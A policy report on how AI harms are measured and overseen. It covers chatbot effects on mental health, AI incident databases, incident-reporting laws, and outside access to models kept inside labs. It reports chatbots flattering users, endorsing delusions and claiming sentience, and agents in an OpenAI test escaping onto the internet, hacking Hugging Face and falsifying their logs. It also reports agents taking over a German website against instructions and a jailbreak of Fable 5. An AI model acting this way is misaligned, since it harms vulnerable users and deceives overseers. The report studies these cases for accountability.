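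OpenAI's figure is therefore roughly what one might expect if ChatGPT had no effect on suicidal thinking, but it is also compatible with serious harm. If ChatGPT drove one weekly user in 10,000 to plan suicide, that would be 80,000 people, yet the share would rise only from 0.14% to 0.15%. Nobody could detect that increase without knowing what the share would have been otherwise.

To separate harm caused by a chatbot from distress that users already had, researchers need to compare people who are alike except in their use of the chatbot. They could randomly assign people to use one or not and follow the health of both groups, but suicide is so rare that the trial would need an enormous number of people. A company could run a larger comparison by giving a safer model to a randomly chosen half of its users first. To learn about hospital admissions and deaths, it would also have to link its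 records to medical ones, with the users' consent.

### Reports from users, families and doctors

Outsiders have mostly had to start from individual cases. The Human Line Project, a Montreal-based support group for people who say that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, had about 200 members in January 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). The group has documented 414 cases, according to Audience Intelligence, which was relaying a BBC investigation.

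*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 usable accounts that people had sent to the researchers through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of clinicians read each account and found signs of delusions in 102. In 50 of these, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the user's beliefs. The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four mentioned a death by suicide.

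These numbers cannot give a rate of harm, because the people who filled in the form wanted to report harm, nobody verified their accounts, and the study has no denominator. The clinicians initially disagreed about delusions in 29% of the accounts. About two thirds of the cases involved ChatGPT, which may only reflect its popularity. Morrin and one co-author receive OpenAI funding for other research, but the company had no role in this study. The study presents the accounts as an early warning, not as evidence of how common the harm is or what causes it.

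Most of the harm for which people gave a date began between April and September 2025. The timing may be a clue to the cause, since OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made its GPT-4o model agree with users too readily. But only 86 accounts included a date, and the form opened in August 2025, so people were more likely to report recent harm.

Chat logs provide better evidence of what the chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages supplied by 19 users or their families. An AI model classified the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts,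 the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

The researchers did not need a company's permission to obtain the chat logs, because users can share their own conversations. But the study included only logs that showed signs of delusions, so its percentages describe what happens in such conversations and cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

Searching medical records does not depend on people coming forward. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The notes of 126 patients contained one of these words, and in 38 cases they suggested that a chatbot might have made the patient worse, most often by feeding delusions. The notes of 32 patients described uses that might help, such as understanding symptoms or easing loneliness. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the lead researcher,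 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, calls the 38 cases the "tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The count therefore understates chatbot use among patients, but this does not show that chatbots caused the problems in the cases found.

A single case can suggest a cause more strongly when the person was healthy beforehand. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. During eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed his beliefs. He was hospitalized, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full time. But mania sometimes begins at his age without chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic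 psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case, in which the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

Illness can also lead to heavier use of a chatbot. One psychiatrist quoted in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study from South Korea, noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed. A doctor who saw only the heavy use and the relapse could easily conclude that the use had caused the relapse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the medical literature, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

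### Safety tests and controlled trials

Safety tests can at least show how a chatbot responds to a given situation. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested it and found failures in five areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published a few days later, covers similar findings about the alerts parents are supposed to receive.

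Such failures are serious because parents may rely on an alert that never comes. But testers look for weaknesses, so their results do not show how often safeguards fail real teenagers. OpenAI's tests have the same limitation because the company built them around difficult cases. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

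Many tests also use a single question, whereas the worst reported cases developed over thousands of messages. *DelusionEval* (2026) therefore builds its tests from long conversations that real users had with chatbots. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards need to be more reliable in long conversations, and it has added its own tests for such conversations.

The few trials with a comparison group are more encouraging but narrower in scope. Moore and colleagues cite one in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot, and their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help. But the chatbot was designed for treatment, and some of the benefit may have come from simply receiving attention.

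OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial of ordinary ChatGPT use that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab. They randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different ways of using the chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier by the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have led to heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT itself made people better or worse off.

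Older people may benefit from this kind of company. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. In a 12-week study of 50 older adults with chronic pain, depression fell in both groups. Both used a voice assistant, so there was no group without one for comparison, and the assistant may not have been the reason.

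Chatbots could help most of the people who confide in them and still badly harm a few. The average effect would hide this, just as the national average dose of iodine-131 hid the much higher doses received by children near the Nevada tests. A trial of a thousand people is too small to detect a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

### Lawsuits over individual users

Families and governments acted before better studies were available. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included claims of addiction, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". By February 2026, a California court had combined some of the cases into one proceeding. Congress has held five hearings on chatbots and mental health.

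Individual tragedies seem to have driven this response more than OpenAI's percentages did. Chung et al. (2026) studied news reports about psychiatric harm from AI and found that they concentrated on severe outcomes, especially suicides among young people. Of the 60 articles for which the information was available, 51 included calls for regulation.

In June 2026 several states demanded documents from OpenAI about the safety of its users, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), and Florida became the first state to sue the company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued in September and that OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits.

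On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of hurting children and "lying to Iowans" about safety, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

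The states are using consumer protection law, which partly avoids the problem of missing statistics because a state can show that a company misled people about its product without estimating how many users the product harmed. Australia's claim against France had a similar advantage. The lawsuits may also force OpenAI to hand over internal records, although a court could keep private conversations sealed.

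OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies for the whole industry. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are weak evidence against the states' claims, because most teenagers could use ChatGPT safely for homework while a small number came to harm, and the average doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend on it.

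ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* describes California's move to make chatbots direct suicidal users to emergency help. The state's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, imposes this duty on companion chatbots, which can serve as a friend or partner. From July 2027, their operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will depend partly on how readily each chatbot makes referrals, so a company that improves its safeguards could appear to have more users in crisis.

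### Changes to the chatbots

The companies changed their products while the cases were still under way. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended role play for people under 18. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions and sending sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes another feature, which lets an adult user choose someone for the company to notify if the user may need help.

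OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses in difficult conversations. The two results compare the update with different earlier models, so they do not contradict each other. The clinicians' judgement is the better evidence because it did not rely on OpenAI's automated system, although OpenAI recruited them and they agreed with each other in only 71% to 77% of cases. Neither result measures whether fewer users came to harm.

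### OpenAI and the AEC

OpenAI judges the safety of a product it sells and holds most of the data about it, much as the AEC did with the bomb tests. It also decides what counts as an acceptable response, and a response that meets its standard can still do harm, as a permissible dose of radiation can. OpenAI does not necessarily know everything in its records. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

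OpenAI published its estimates without being legally required to, whereas the AEC classified even the existence of its bone survey. OpenAI was under pressure after widely reported suicides, and it used the same announcement to promote its improved model. Even so, the figures brought it unwelcome headlines, such as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also has a better reason than the AEC had to keep the underlying data private, because people tell ChatGPT things they would not tell their families.

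The larger problem is that outsiders cannot check the estimates. Consumers Union could check the official milk figures by buying milk in shops, but outsiders cannot collect a random sample of ChatGPT conversations without OpenAI's help. Users can donate their own conversations, as families in St. Louis donated baby teeth. But children lose their baby teeth whether or not fallout has harmed them, whereas most people who have shared their chat logs did so because they believed a chatbot had harmed them.

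## AI incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Outsiders cannot search AI companies' chat logs, but several public databases collect cases of AI harm of every kind that reach the news or the courts. These databases depend on what journalists notice. Since January 2026, California has also required developers of frontier models to report the most serious incidents to the state, and the European Union, New York and Illinois have passed their own rules. The official reports could fill some of the gaps in the databases, but the public sees very little of them.

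### From news story to numbered incident

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public document. Its editors decide whether the document describes an incident, which they define as an alleged event in which an AI system was implicated in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. They do not rule on whether the allegation is true. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out their criteria. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it counts if a worker cuts power to a dangerous robot just in time, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. General warnings, laboratory demonstrations and ordinary outages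 don't count.

Incident 1558 concerns an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026, which reportedly contained legal errors generated by AI. The motion counts as an incident because filing it burdened the court and the other parties. Errors caught in a private draft would not have counted. The incident is dated to the filing rather than to the news coverage. Under the editors' rules, any later article, apology or court sanction is added to incident 1558 as a further report, so the case counts as one incident regardless of how much coverage it receives.

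The editors then label the incident, pairing each specific name with a general class. The guide uses this case as an example and pairs Sullivan & Cromwell with "law firms", the bankruptcy court with "courts", and the parties in the case with "parties to legal proceedings". If a firm has not disclosed which AI tool it used, editors must not guess the developer from the firm's clients and can label the tool only as a system for drafting legal documents.

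The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted by Globaia. It added 148 between May and July 2026. The largest groups among these were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25), according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents with software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of 2025. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and news that is neither. An incident is an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical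 infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. Another AI model writes the summary and adds labels such as the country, industry and type of harm.

In early December 2026 OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries. It had held about 18,935 when its newest entry was dated 10 November, 25 days earlier, so it was growing by

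(19,660 − 18,935) ÷ 25 = 29 entries a day

or more than 10,000 a year. The AI Incident Database was adding fewer than two a day over the summer.

Much of this difference comes from the definitions. Of 17 entries that the monitor dated 4 or 5 December, 11 were labelled hazards. These included a warning about AI from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, another from Bill Gates, and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude all three. The labels can also be wrong. The monitor classed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped the victim from losing any money.

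The monitor also counts some events more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. On 4 December the monitor listed a possible European investigation into hacks by AI agents as a new entry, although the hacks had happened months before. On the same day, it listed one fall in Bitcoin's price twice.

### MIT's tracker and the agreement between coders

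The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same definition of an incident and the same gaps. It uses an AI model to classify them by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents and reports that about half were intentional and only 2% happened before a system's release. The 2% figure may be low only because outsiders rarely hear about what happens inside a laboratory.

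The finer classifications are less reliable. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified the same ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the EU risk level. Four of the eight AI models tested agreed with the experts' final EU ratings less than chance would produce. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until the best model matched the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications. But they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, so the result probably overstates how well the model would classify other incidents. They plan a larger study. Until then, figures such as the tracker's 26% of incidents at the EU's "high risk" level are rough.

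Human coders have had similar trouble with larger samples. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three public databases. The coders' agreement on how each system had failed was 0.67, below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. According to the study, every incident reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than through a child's own account.

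### What a rising total can mean

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Over roughly the same period, chatbots went from few users to hundreds of millions, so the number of recorded incidents per user may well have fallen. That would not prove that AI had become safer, because the share of incidents that get recorded may also have changed. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, public interest in AI makes journalists report more incidents, but each incident becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The study suggests that underreporting is by far the larger effect.

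The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share partly corrects for growing press attention, but it still measures incidents against news coverage rather than the use of AI. More articles about new products or stock prices would lower the share even if AI became no safer.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why some harms are much more likely to enter a database than others. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose that a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each stage, while an unfair decision inside a company has a 30% chance. The chances of reaching the database are then

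0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%

If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 80 times as many shocking replies as cases of the other harm. The percentages are invented, but the framework gives similar examples, in which a viral post about an American chatbot is very likely to enter the database and a bias case that someone has to pursue through the courts is less likely to.

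The editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added in the summer of 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-made videos around its election and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to conclude that Kosovo had more incidents than other places. Its neighbours may have had as many that nobody looked for, in the same way that fallout hot spots could be missed where nobody took measurements.

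Incidents also have no standard size, so the number of incidents cannot measure the amount of harm. In the same batch, one entry covers a system that misread graduates' names at an Arizona college, and another covers Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users. The guide tells editors not to create a separate entry for every image in a campaign, so even the roughly three million sexualized images that Grok made in 11 days would add very little to the total. Giving each image its own entry would be worse, because those entries would far outnumber all the others.

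Counts for individual companies are just as hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's owner. This could mean that OpenAI's products are less safe, or only that hundreds of millions of people use them and journalists write about them. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a measure of how much people use each system.

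The databases are much better evidence that a kind of harm exists than of how common it is. They preserve the documents, so others can check a case, but they have no sampling plan and don't receive reports of cases in which nothing went wrong. Consumers Union, by contrast, chose its cities and dairies before it knew what was in the milk, so clean samples were as informative as contaminated ones.

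### California's 15-day reports

A legal duty to report could reveal incidents that never reach the press. California's SB 53 was the first American law to impose this duty on developers of frontier models. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

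The law lists four triggers:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

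Amendments to the bill narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The limits became clear in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test of hacking skills had broken out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the triggers did not apply because nobody was hurt. The fourth trigger is more debatable, because some agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, and a test of hacking skills is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. But the state would also have had to find that the behaviour showed a materially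 greater risk of catastrophe.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, because an agency that received reports of every minor breach might miss the important ones. But an incident in which agents escape a test and attack another company is the kind of warning a state would want before anyone is hurt. OpenAI itself later asked California to expand the law's safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

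The public cannot see the reports. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they are exempt from public-records requests, and Cal OES will send the governor and legislature an anonymized summary each year. Cal OES also receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

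### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no reports are due under it yet. It will require frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to publish their safety frameworks. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

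Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects of all three state laws, but Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, starting in 2028. Under a reporting duty alone, the state depends on the company to recognize and report its own incidents. An auditor could find an incident that the company had overlooked or decided not to report.

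### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The European Union requires reports of a wider range of incidents than California does. Its AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single suicide linked to a chatbot could therefore qualify if the authorities decided that the chatbot had contributed to it, but it would almost certainly not qualify in California.

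The EU's AI Act has two reporting channels. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under the second channel, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so this channel is unlikely to produce many reports before then.

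At least one company, OpenAI, has filed an incident report. In May 2026 thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website. The public learned of this from Reuters in early September. Three days later a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received OpenAI's report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

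The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about other incidents in which their models gained access to outside organizations. It asked after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

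### Who gets to see the reports

So far, the mandatory systems give much more information to the authorities than to the public. This is still better than in the AEC's time, because a government office that does not sell AI can now question the companies and in some cases fine them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, supports this approach but says California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

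Some details should stay secret, such as a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet or a user's private messages. Companies may also report more candidly if they do not expect each report to become evidence in a lawsuit. But these reasons mostly support removing details or delaying publication. They do not justify making the public wait a year to learn how many incidents there were, or withholding the names of the companies that had them. Only a few developers are large enough to matter here, and an anonymized total of five incidents could mean one at each of five companies or five at the same one.

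Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law is working. If California's first summary lists no incidents, this could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that the law's definition of an incident didn't cover what happened. The Hugging Face hack shows that the last explanation is a real possibility, but people know this only because OpenAI disclosed the hack and gave outside investigators limited access.

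## Models kept inside the laboratory: what outsiders can measure

OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents that hacked Hugging Face came from a test inside the company, and that one of the models behind them was a research prototype it never meant to release. A rule about public release would not have applied to that prototype. After the 1963 treaty, nuclear tests continued underground, with far less fallout but also far less public attention. Limits on releasing AI models could similarly move some of the risk out of view.

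Keeping an AI model inside a laboratory is only partly like moving nuclear tests underground. Most people came into contact with nuclear tests through fallout, so underground testing removed most of the exposure. Keeping a model internal also prevents one large class of harm, misuse by the public. Users could not have made millions of sexualized images with a version of Grok that only xAI's staff could use. But an internal model can still attack other people's computers during a test or speed up work on its successor.

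### Models for chosen users

In 2026 the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release, and they offer some models only to selected users. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which is for the general public, blocks many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 blocks fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

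The government's own checks are also hard for outsiders to see. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before its release. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question outsiders could not answer.

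### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from both models under export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

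Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter it received gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also criticizes the order as arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger.

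Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter before the models came back. The filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned for the general public on 1 July. In a letter that Reuters saw, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. He could reimpose the controls if the company did not do these things.

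The episode shows that a government can quickly remove a hosted model from the market, which it could not do with an open-weight one. But such an order covers little. Anthropic describes this one as restricting foreigners, so American employees could have kept using both models inside the company throughout those weeks.

### Time to fix the flaws

Restricting a release can protect the public. Anthropic states that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model. If the company had sold it to everyone at once, attackers and defenders would have started searching the same software on the same day. Giving it to defenders first lets them repair vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally good tool, though the delay protects the public much less if nobody uses it to make repairs.

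The protection also depends on which defenders have access. Hugging Face was not in OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not tell defenders from attackers and blocked them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the attack.

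### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has had the closest outside look at how a laboratory uses its models internally. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help to build better models, progress could outpace safety testing, and the public might learn of it only when the new models went on sale.

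Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's arrangements with Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff at the company, who held about 15 interviews with employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

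The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models had risen before and after October 2025:

rate since October 2025 ÷ rate from March 2024 to October 2025 ≈ 1.9

At that speed, a year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

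Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Scripps News (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, summarizes the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

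METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, so without that help the rate would have been roughly

1 + 0.2 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times the earlier one. This is the weakest step, because it depends on judgement more than on measurement, and METR thought that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

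The speed-up may be smaller, since METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case their scores could hide part of a real acceleration. METR could not determine which explanation was right. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the finding does not seem to simply reflect its expectations.

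### The redacted evidence

Readers cannot check most of the case for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public has to take METR's word for one of its most important findings, that nothing obvious would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

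Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how it trains its models might help others copy them, much as the AEC could argue that the ash from Bravo would reveal the bomb's design. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods would make the danger worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a given deletion served. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could let officials read the evidence without giving it to rivals.

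The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it.

### Anthropic's reports on itself

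Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that they will automate research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with the February 2026 report that this risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind the report was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see.

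In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was therefore defensible, but readers could not learn from it how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

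METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further after reading her colleagues' November assessment, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

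### Inspectors and milk

Consumers Union could buy milk without the AEC's permission, and anyone who doubted its results could test milk from the same shops. METR could do its assessment only because Anthropic let it in, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public would see. Nobody else can repeat it without a similar invitation. OpenAI also let investigators in after the Hugging Face hack, but InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they had only six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the team was two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

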